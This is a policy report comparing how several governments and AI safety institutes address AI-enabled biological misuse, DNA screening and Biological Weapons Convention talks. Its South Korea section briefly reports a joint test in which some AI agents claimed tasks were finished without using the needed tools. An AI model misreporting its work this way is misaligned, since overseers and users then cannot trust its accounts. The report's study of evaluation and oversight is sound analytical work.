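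The reply weakens the case for promotion alone, but it isn't an argument against building biofoundries. Unlike an ordinary laboratory, a public biofoundry requires every user to apply, so its operator could screen applicants and their designs much as careful DNA suppliers screen orders. Screening would cost little compared with the facility itself. South Korea already has rules for applications and data agreements, and could add these checks through its guidelines or the terms of use. India could do the same at its hubs before they open to large numbers of users.

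Such checks would not reach a company that owns its equipment or buys DNA from a private supplier. As costs fall, more companies will be able to do that, and the public biofoundries will handle a smaller share of the work. South Korea and India would then need to impose a rule on the whole market, including companies they had spent years encouraging to grow.

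## AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and Australia

Besides regulating laboratories and DNA suppliers, governments can test whether AI models would help someone misuse biology. Britain's AI Security Institute runs such tests and publishes some of its findings. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and Australia also have AI safety institutes, but as of early December 2026 none of the six was known to have published a test for biological misuse. Most of their published work concerns AI agents, languages other than English, cybersecurity and advice to companies.

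### Hosts, staff and money

| Country | Start | Host and legal basis | Staff or money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a government technology agency; administrative decision | About 30 staff in March 2026, with plans to double |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University; administrative decision | S$50 million, granted to the centre before it became the institute |
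| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute; AI Basic Act | No current figure found |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department; administrative decision | C$50 million promised in June 2026 |
| France | January 2025 | The prime minister's defence secretariat and the economy ministry; administrative decision | No separate budget found |
| Australia | 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources; administrative decision | Reportedly A$29.9 million over four years |

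The Australian figure comes from an unsigned web article, *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2026), so it is less reliable than the others.

Only South Korea has a law that provides for its institute. Ministers in the other five countries could probably reorganise or close theirs without a vote in parliament. None of the six institutes is known to have the power to make a developer hand over a model.

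### Japan's guides and annual report

Japan's institute mainly helps companies test their own systems. Its guide lists ten things to check, including fairness, privacy and data quality. The closest to biological misuse is the control of "toxic output", which covers information about terrorism and crime, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). A company could include questions about pathogens under that heading, but the institute has no separate category for biology.

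In September 2025 the institute released free software and datasets for running these checks, and about ten companies joined a task force to improve them. The companies found that nobody had set clear thresholds for a safe result, and that the software lacked test questions for particular industries. A separate group of more than 30 organisations has teams for robotics, healthcare, data quality and certification. Healthcare is the closest to biology, but the group aims to promote the safe use of AI, not to prevent weapons development.

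The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers a year of guides, standards meetings, international visits and training courses, but mentions no biological tests. It includes a plan to build an environment for testing other organisations' models and then use it for the "evaluation of frontier AI abuse". That phrase would cover biological misuse, but the only kind of attack the institute mentions there is a cyberattack.

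Japan could connect AI testing with pathogen control without creating a new body. A council of 12 ministries and agencies sets policy for its AI safety institute. The council includes the health ministry, which administers the pathogen rules, and the National Police Agency, which leads on terrorism. But the institute says this structure slows its work because these bodies have different rules for handling information. It also struggles to hire AI specialists, partly because of limits on civil service pay. Both problems would be worse for biological testing, which involves more sensitive information and rarer skills.

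### South Korea's tests and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute has tested many models but published little about the results. In May 2026 it released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested since January 2025. The list included the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but no scores. ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) reported that people in the industry suspected the scores were withheld partly out of embarrassment, because they would show how far Korean models lagged behind American ones.

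The institute published its first detailed report in June, on a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Some agents did their work well but mishandled the data, and some reported tasks as finished when they had not used the necessary tools. The director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from then on unless the company concerned refused.

The institute may be closer to biological testing than this record suggests. On 17 June it signed an agreement with OpenAI to share methods and benchmarks for testing models in "high-risk" fields. OpenAI considers biology a main area of risk, so the agreement could easily cover it, but ZDNet Korea doesn't name the fields in its account. The science ministry's agreement with Anthropic a day later covers AI agents, misuse in Korean-language settings, finance and cybersecurity. In October, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드]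 ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reported from a visit to the institute that it was testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous behaviour. "National security" could include biological weapons, though the description doesn't mention them.

The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, has applied since 22 January 2026. It lets the science minister set up or designate an AI safety institute to study risks and work with foreign partners, though the institute had opened a month before the law passed. The Act also requires developers of "high-performance" AI to identify, assess and reduce risks over a system's lifetime. A draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. (Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes this as a number of operations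 per second, but the Act counts the total used in training.)

Even this duty has little force for now, because the government will impose no fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and Lee wants higher penalties because this amount means little to a large company. The threshold may also exclude most Korean models. Lee describes public concern about deepfakes, election disinformation and abusive chatbots, but mentions no provision on weapons.

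South Korea only partly meets the measure on legal duties for AI developers, because the Act's duty is general and doesn't clearly cover biological misuse, whereas the EU's rules do.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's institute does much of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds university scientists. Part of the institute's new funding will pay for published evaluations of models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The government also plans AI research with police, security and intelligence agencies, but the topics are fraud, extortion, cyber defence, threat detection and data protection. No published biological test or dataset from the institute was found.

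Under the Public Health Agency of Canada's 2026 guideline, researchers should consider whether AI could let someone with little training reproduce their work. A university committee cannot answer that without knowing what current models can do, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute would be the obvious body to find out.

Australia's institute is too new to have much of a record. It aims to test new models and applications, help regulators respond to harms, and influence how AI develops at home and abroad. Its "About us" page lists memorandums of understanding with leading AI companies and joint tests on data leaks, fraud and cyber threats, but nothing on biology.

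The institute can draw on pathogen experts at CSIRO, the national science agency, which is one of its technical partners and runs Australia's high-containment laboratory for animal diseases. Another partner, the Australian Signals Directorate, is an intelligence agency that can handle secret material. The campaigners who wrote to the agriculture minister in May 2026 wanted the institute to help review the rules on synthetic DNA, which would give it a biological task even before it tested a model.

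### Singapore's separate biosecurity centres

Singapore's institute has been one of the most active in joint testing. Besides the exercise with South Korea, it has published reports from the international tests described below. Singapore also runs a yearly red-teaming challenge in which participants from several countries try to make models produce undesirable output. None of this published work is about biological misuse.

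Researchers elsewhere in Singapore do study AI-enabled biological risk. Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025), in *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments often regulate AI and the life sciences separately, which leaves it unclear whether the developer or the scientist is responsible when a tool enables harm. They want the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN to discuss AI in its planned biosafety and biosecurity network. They also warn that AI increasingly helps novices, though the large 2026 trial later found no clear effect on beginners' laboratory success. Their school is part of Nanyang Technological University, which also hosts the AI safety institute, so the two groups could cooperate without a change in government policy.

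The Asia Centre for Health Security (ACHS), at the National University of Singapore, does biosecurity training and policy research but does not test AI models. It researches how Asian countries regulate gene synthesis, and offers a biosecurity simulation exercise and workshops on deliberate attacks and laboratory safety. This work could still help governments in the region, few of which have rules on DNA orders.

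Singapore controls dangerous pathogens through its Biological Agents and Toxins Act of 2005, which applies regardless of who funds the work. Singapore is not known to require DNA suppliers to screen orders or AI developers to assess biological risk. Its government joined the 2024 statement in Seoul that named help with biological weapons as a possible severe risk of AI, but this is only partial official recognition. The think-tank's report is not official recognition because it does not represent the government's position.

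### France's biosecurity council and its questionnaire

In France, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, jointly steers INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI. INESIA is a partnership of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and its tasks include analysing risks to national security. SGDSN also runs the National Consultative Council for Biosecurity (CNCB) with the Academy of Sciences. No published work by INESIA on biology was found, nor any joint project between INESIA and the council.

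A 2015 decree created France's CNCB, which has six scientists and six officials. It advises the government on how people could misuse the life sciences and how to prevent it. The council has recommended that institutions report worrying dual-use research confidentially, that the council hear appeals over sensitive publications, and that France press for international controls on transfers of gene sequences.

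France has since introduced a review of gain-of-function research. SGDSN's *Dual use research of concern in life sciences* (2026) explains that the review's designers deliberately avoided new regulation and left research organisations to run it.

A virologist who plans an experiment answers nine questions with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", such as whether the work could make an agent more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat or detect. A single "yes" means the project may be dual-use, and the researcher must weigh its risks against its benefits. A committee of researchers, ethicists and lawyers at the organisation then examines the project before it receives funding. If the committee takes on the project, it suggests precautions and follows the work through to publication. The researcher gets a certificate of this supervision for the funding agency.

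SGDSN's description explains what happens after a "yes" answer but not after an "uncertain" one, which may be the most honest answer for an organism that AI helped design. One of the nine questions asks about creating an infectious agent with unknown properties, so the form could catch such an organism. It would probably miss the AI design software, because the questions concern the production of altered microbes and a group that only trains a biological design tool could answer "no" to all of them.

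The council did, however, discuss the software at its seminar in October 2024, where participants in a round table considered how AI, freely available biological data and synthetic biology could together produce new agents. They raised the idea of "black box" databases for problematic sequences, which would presumably let people use the data without seeing it. They also discussed "data poisoning", or deliberately corrupting public data to make it less useful for training, and concluded that it would delay beneficial uses far more than malicious ones.

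The seminar gave design tools more attention than most governments do, but it did not set policy. France officially recognizes AI-enabled biological risk mainly through the EU, which is also the main source of its legal duties on AI developers. Mistral, the leading French developer, answers to the AI Office in Brussels for its most capable models.

### What the international network has tested

All six institutes belong to an international network that the United States launched in November 2024. The other members are the United States, Britain, the EU and Kenya. Britain has coordinated the network since November 2025, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute. The members have since dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

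The network has published three joint tests:

- The first, in late 2024, compared how countries test the same model. It covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
- The second, which the members reported on in mid-2025, examined how well models and their safeguards work in different languages.
- The third, published in July 2025, looked at AI agents and the risks of data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

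None took biological misuse as its subject.

That work began between pairs of governments. In the week the network first met, the American and British institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered its biological abilities. Two countries with a long history of sharing secrets can do this more easily than ten members with different laws on classified information. That would explain why the network chose subjects its members could discuss openly, though the network has not given this as its reason.

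Newer partnerships in Asia have covered the same subjects as the network. In October 2026 about 30 people from the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluations and methods for attacking models that handle images as well as text. The article mentions no session on biology.

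### What biological testing needs

Designing useful biological tests requires people who understand both biology and AI models. SecureBio, the American organisation that will write biological tests for the EU, describes its staff in *2025 in Review* as a mix of virologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy specialists. It has tried to move from testing whether a model knows biology to the much harder task of testing whether the model meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm. An evaluator may need a security clearance to judge that, because some of the best evidence on why past weapons programmes failed is secret. Japan's institute has about 30 people, some part-time, to cover every kind of AI risk.

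The questions in a biological test are sensitive too. Publishing them could point readers to the knowledge an institute considers most dangerous. Models might also learn the answers from the internet, which would make later scores meaningless. Japan's approach of releasing its software and datasets to everyone works well for privacy or fairness tests but would be a bad way to distribute a biological test. South Korea's new policy of publishing as much as possible would need an exception for biological tests.

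Testers also need a version of the model with few or no safeguards, which only the developer can provide, and they need it before release if their results are to affect the release. Japan, South Korea and Australia all have agreements with leading companies, and Japan hopes that its partnerships will bring early access to new models, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which cites The Japan Times.

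The American government, as well as companies, decides who can use the most advanced models. In June 2026 it restricted them to American nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. In October, after reports that the White House had restricted Britain's early access for safety testing, Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep it (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). Smaller institutes have less to offer the United States in return for access.

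It often makes sense for small institutes to rely on other institutes' tests, because a model's knowledge of virology doesn't depend on where the tester works. A careful British result is also useful in Ottawa or Singapore. Small institutes add more by testing what others cannot, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in Korean or Malay as in English. They could extend that work to biological safeguards using questions supplied by a trusted partner.

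Relying on foreign test results fails for models that only one country has a reason to test. South Korea's science minister promised a domestic cybersecurity model by the end of 2026 and wants the country to consider building a frontier model to match Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026). Japan also wants to depend less on foreign AI. If either country builds a very capable general-purpose model, its own institute may be the only public body able to test it for biological risk before release. An institute that depends on foreign results also has to trust the summary it receives, because it can't check the test questions.

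### What the lack of publications can mean

Some of the six institutes may do biological work in secret. France's institute is partly under a defence secretariat, and Australia's works with an intelligence agency. Japan's defence ministry and National Security Secretariat help direct its institute. South Korea's institute tests for national security risks, which could include pathogens. These links make classified testing possible but aren't evidence that it happens.

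Based on published information, none of the six countries meets the measure on state testing. France benefits indirectly from tests the European Commission has commissioned. A single announcement could change the assessment for any of the other five.

Secrecy better explains why an institute would withhold test questions and scores than why it would say nothing at all. Britain's institute has reported results from its biology tests without publishing the questions.

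## Why the concern gathered in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain lead in funding, public attention and the testing of AI models for biological misuse, and they run the best-known government testing programmes. The EU, however, places stronger legal duties on AI developers. The most convincing explanation for the two countries' lead is that they already had paid biosecurity specialists when chatbots appeared, and that AI companies were willing to share models with their governments. Weapons history, competing priorities and secrecy explain less.

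### Access to the leading AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and Google DeepMind is based in London. All three companies test their own models for biological risk. Officials in Washington and London could therefore hear about a worrying result directly from the people who found it, sometimes before the model was released to the public.

China also has strong AI developers, and its officials assess AI systems before release, though mainly for political content. Working close to the models led researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory to test for biological risk, but no ministry is known to have made such tests routine. Strong AI companies are therefore not enough to produce a government programme.

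Britain's experience also suggests that access is only part of the explanation. Most of the leading developers are foreign, but Britain set up its institute in 2023 and persuaded them to let it test their models, so its access was partly a result of its concern. The test results then gave ministers their own evidence, which probably sustained that concern.

France is a weaker test of this explanation than China. Mistral has not led the field in capability, so French officials have had less reason for alarm. The AI Office in Brussels also supervises Mistral's most capable models.

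### Weapons programmes and the anthrax letters

The American and British governments both developed biological weapons, gave them up, and kept laboratories to defend against them. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. In 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act, which provided $5.6 billion over ten years for medical countermeasures, and the government created an advisory board on dual-use research. When chatbots arrived, the American government already employed people to think about deliberate outbreaks.

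Other countries with similar histories reacted differently. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, but at recent treaty talks Russian diplomats have pressed for scrutiny of other countries' overseas military laboratories. Canada worked on biological weapons with Britain and the United States during the Second World War. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Global Threats of Biological Weapons and the West’s Vulnerability* (2025) groups it with those two countries as having invested billions in biodefence, but Canada's national AI strategy doesn't mention pathogens.

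France is the most useful case because it has both a military biodefence programme and a standing biosecurity council. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *The Fight against Biological Weapons* (2026), France banned biological weapons at home in 1972 but joined the Biological Weapons Convention only in 1984 because it objected to its lack of verification. The French biodefence programme monitors disease among troops, detects biological agents, and develops vaccines and antidotes that could also protect civilians.

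The ministry attributes the continuing threat partly to advances in genetics and nanotechnology. Its text mentions neither AI nor the biosecurity council, although the ministry updated it in August 2026. The council discussed AI design tools at its 2024 seminar, so a standing body that only advises can notice the problem without the rest of the government taking it up.

### Who pays the specialists

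The main philanthropic funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its biosecurity team reported in *Request for Proposals* (2026) that it had awarded hundreds of millions of dollars and expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. A March 2026 copy of its fund page, kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki, lists more than $260 million in total across over 140 grants.

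Some of the largest known grants went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which helped write the Tianjin Guidelines. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes a $16 million grant as the funder's largest in biosecurity at that time, and a second page with the same title records a larger one in 2019. Two American policy organisations, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, also received several million dollars each, according to Longterm Wiki's *Council on Strategic Risks* (2026) and its records of the commission's 2022 and 2025 grants.

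| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Fellowship for future biosecurity leaders | October 2016 | $2.7 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | General support and other work | January 2017 | $16.0 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Biosecurity and global catastrophic risks | September 2019 | $20.2 million |
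| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Doctoral programme | After February 2020 | $3.9 million |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | July 2022 | $5.2 million |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Fellowships, policy work and general operations | November 2024 | $6.5 million |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | January 2025 | $4.6 million |

These seven grants add up to about $59 million, more than a fifth of the total in March 2026. General support lets an organisation keep its staff between projects, and the fellowships train people who may later work in government. An American official who needs advice on engineered pathogens can therefore find someone who has studied them for years.

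Coefficient Giving took the same approach in its 2026 call for proposals. It wanted to fund AI evaluations rigorous enough to prompt action, advocacy for enforceable DNA screening laws in the United States, the EU and other "key jurisdictions", and fellowships to bring new people into the field. The call also offered money for protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, so its budget is not a measure of spending on AI. Applicants could come from any country. By comparison, the European Commission's CBRN testing contract was worth €1.8 million over three years.

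Philanthropy expanded a community that already existed. The Johns Hopkins fellowship, for example, was running before Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant. Funders choose places where capable organisations can use the money, so the grants are partly a result of American expertise. But the grants paid people to keep working on engineered pathogens when governments were busy with other threats. I think this explains better than the anthrax letters do why specialists were ready to study the risks from AI.

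The funding also creates a problem of independence. In *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, Stewart called the evidence on the current threat mixed but urged the United States to lead on DNA screening. He disclosed that he had worked for Open Philanthropy and that it was the main funder of Transformer, which published the article. Such links do not make an argument wrong, but organisations that agree with one another may share a funder.

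### What other governments put first

Van der Kley, a researcher at the Australian National University, argues that few states want to regulate technologies that could produce biological weapons because these weapons have usually been ineffective on the battlefield (van der Kley (2026), in *Voluntary Weapons Control*). This might explain why governments in general do little, but it can't explain the differences between countries, because the weapons would be just as ineffective for American and British forces.

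Competing needs explain more, particularly in poorer countries. In a May 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Trajano and Jeselyn wrote that AI was valuable for disease surveillance in Southeast Asia, which has dense populations and a history of outbreaks. Singapore already uses AI to predict dengue. They also wrote that standards for dual-use research were still developing and varied widely across the region.

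The Pandemic Fund (2026), an international fund that helps countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. Its first three funding rounds support 128 countries. A health ministry that needs outside money for ordinary disease surveillance has good reason to leave AI-designed pathogens for later.

Rich countries have different priorities, such as farm pests in Australia and New Zealand, industrial growth in South Korea and cyberattacks in Japan. The American government also worried more about hacking than biology in 2026, but it still issued a DNA screening policy that November. Officials could revise an earlier framework and draw on specialists who had been asking for stronger rules. A country with neither would have to start from scratch.

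### Secrecy and English-language sources

The pattern may partly reflect which governments state their concerns publicly. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, warned publicly that AI could increase the danger from existing biological weapons or make new ones easier to develop, including for non-state groups. Another country's intelligence service might hold the same view and keep it private.

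English-language sources also influence coverage elsewhere. Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026), a Brazilian report on AI and biological weapons, gives two recent examples: McCallum's speech and a report by Anthropic. Brazilians who follow the subject in Portuguese may therefore learn mostly about Britain and the United States.

Experts in other countries have discussed the danger, though often at meetings that American organisations arranged or helped arrange. A working group connected with the Center for a New American Security met specialists in Geneva and Shanghai in 2025, according to INHR/CNAS. In February 2024 scientists from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste to practise advising the Biological Weapons Convention's members on AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*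 (2024) describes the exercise. The partnership is a global network of science academies with offices in Trieste and Washington.

Language and secrecy still leave much unexplained. Australia and New Zealand publish in English, yet neither has published model tests for biological misuse or adopted a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. A government could keep its tests secret, but it could hardly hide such a law, because the suppliers would have to know about it.

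### What the available indices measure

No published index appears to rank governments by the attention they give AI-enabled biological risk. The best-known ranking in a related field is the Global Health Security Index, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Economist's research arm. Its 2019 edition used public information to score 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics, and placed the United States first and Britain second. COVID-19 arrived within months, and the Transatlantic Dialogue Center pointed out that both countries struggled.

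The index favours countries that publish their plans, and American organisations helped choose its questions. It measures general preparedness, so a high score is not evidence that officials are worried about AI. It also failed to predict how countries would perform in a pandemic. That is a reason to distrust any ranking based mostly on official documents, including the five-measure comparison used here, because published rules may be badly enforced and unpublished programmes may work well.

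RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports on a workshop held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions answered questionnaires beforehand and then discussed risk thresholds, research and cooperation. They strongly supported "if-then" rules, which set in advance what a developer or government must do if a model reaches a measured level of danger. The group was small and invited, and RAND published no breakdown by country, so the results cannot show which governments care most.

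Newer tools might eventually allow better comparisons. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the World Health Organization has a tool that takes a government through its own rules step by step, gives it a risk score and identifies priorities. However, governments answer the questions themselves, and a ministry that understands the risk poorly may overrate its rules. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS has a map that helps DNA suppliers follow more than fifty regulatory frameworks. The map could show where rules exist more reliably than a survey of officials.

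### AI and science advice at the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention's members have been negotiating ways to strengthen it since their 2022 review conference, and these talks are the best place to see what governments outside the wealthy democracies want. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group, opened its August 2026 session by citing reports of viruses designed with AI. He said that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges" as well as scientific and medical opportunities. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, records his remarks.

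Guthrie described disputes between governments over who would give scientific advice, who would pay for assistance, and whether exporting countries could refuse to share biotechnology, but none over whether AI is dangerous.

The Convention has no permanent scientific body. Its members have relied on temporary expert panels and occasional national submissions, as the International Science Council (2025) explained. Under the draft agreement, a large Review Group open to all members would discuss new science and report every year. A smaller Reporting Committee would do more focused work, and temporary groups could study particular subjects, possibly including AI. The review conference would receive a compilation of the reports every five years.

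By February 2026 negotiators had agreed that the smaller committee could have up to 25 members, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). Its scientists would act as individuals and not speak for their governments. Participants at a UNIDIR event in August suggested recording disagreements openly in reports, which would be useful for AI because experts disagree about how much it helps attackers. The committee would only advise, and could not inspect a laboratory or make an AI company hand over a model.

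The main positions in 2026 were these:

| Country | Position in the talks |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Questioned references to "legally binding" verification; opposed wording on geographical and gender balance among experts; proposed removing a sentence that refers to the Tianjin Guidelines |
| China | Refused any wording on the Tianjin Guidelines weaker than "acknowledge", after an earlier draft had used "endorse" |
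| India | Wanted any verification to apply equally to all members |
| Niger | Wanted the choice of experts to reflect fair geographical representation |
| Russia | Wanted members to consider its proposal on reporting overseas military laboratories |
| Iran | Wanted members only to "take note" of the Tianjin Guidelines |

The American position on geography matters for AI because most of the organisations that test models for biological risk are in a few rich countries. If their staff dominated the new body, other governments might suspect that its advice would mainly justify restrictions on them. A scientist from a country that imports most of its laboratory equipment might also raise different questions, such as whether a security rule would delay vaccine work.

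The worry about access is older than AI. Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, members agree to help one another use biology for peaceful purposes. Importing countries want to be able to challenge an exporter that refuses to sell them equipment or materials, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could contribute to weapons. India and Norway led the talks on sanctions and trade restrictions in August. Delegates agreed on one paragraph about limits to transfers but left part of it unresolved.

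AI could widen this dispute. A government may see DNA screening as a safety measure in Boston but as another obstacle in Niamey if a supplier cannot verify a local university's documents. Limiting a biological design tool to vetted users could have the same effect. Developing countries therefore have a reason to support scientific advice on AI while opposing controls that rich countries write alone. One answer would be to help their laboratories meet the screening rules. The draft agreement includes a separate mechanism for assistance, with a voluntary fund. The American delegation objected to letting donors outside the Convention, such as the EU, contribute, but most delegations that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors.

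### What must happen before the 2027 review conference

The working group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and held another session in February 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on about 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. Even the formally agreed paragraphs are provisional, because no government has to keep to them if the report fails.

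The working group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). The group decides by consensus, so one government can block its report. The convention's members will then meet from 14 to 16 December and choose the dates of the 2027 review conference. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, one more than in the UN summary cited earlier.

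Meyer wants the 2027 conference to be able to put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise the members might have to wait until the next conference in 2032, a long time in AI. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement in December. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Work under the Protocol could support science advice for investigating alleged attacks, but it has no equivalent of Article X, so developing countries would lose some of their bargaining power over access.

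### Does the attention exceed the evidence?

Some analysts think the concern about AI and biological weapons is too great. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, James Lewis argued that the weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and could infect the attacker. He wrote that AI makes it easier to design better weapons but doesn't change those difficulties. He also considered calls for an international agreement unrealistic, because governments first need to see the threat the same way.

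Lewis counted only two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car, leaving out the 2001 anthrax letters and Japan's use of them in Manchuria. But such attacks have been rare, and his point about delivery still holds. Van der Kley thinks that a lone attacker who designed a new strain without testing it would most likely produce one that didn't work, even with AI tools. The largest trial of beginners found no clear benefit from chatbots, though it was too small to rule one out.

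The newest evidence of attempted misuse is ambiguous. It comes from a set of cases that Anthropic reported blocking in September 2026. According to Último Segundo, the cases included funding requests for gain-of-function research and projects on bird flu variants that might spread more easily among mammals. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could serve medical prevention as well as military purposes. The cases show that trained scientists use chatbots for sensitive work, but they don't establish that the scientists intended harm or that Claude would have made them more dangerous.

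Supporters of the American and British approach have a good answer to Lewis. Weapons that spread from person to person can do far more damage than they have so far, and van der Kley, despite his doubts about lone attackers, wants governments to verify customers who order synthetic DNA. A government can also use tests to find out whether it is worrying too much. If a model gives little help in careful tests, that is a reason to relax some safeguards. A government that does no tests has to rely on the companies or on critics who have seen less than the companies have.

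This answer supports testing and DNA screening better than it supports claims that AI has already put biological weapons within a beginner's reach. Screening would also stop some trained attackers who never use AI, so its value depends less on the disputed evidence. The sums involved are modest. Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to all its biosecurity work in 2026, about a fifth of what the Pandemic Fund allocated in a single round.
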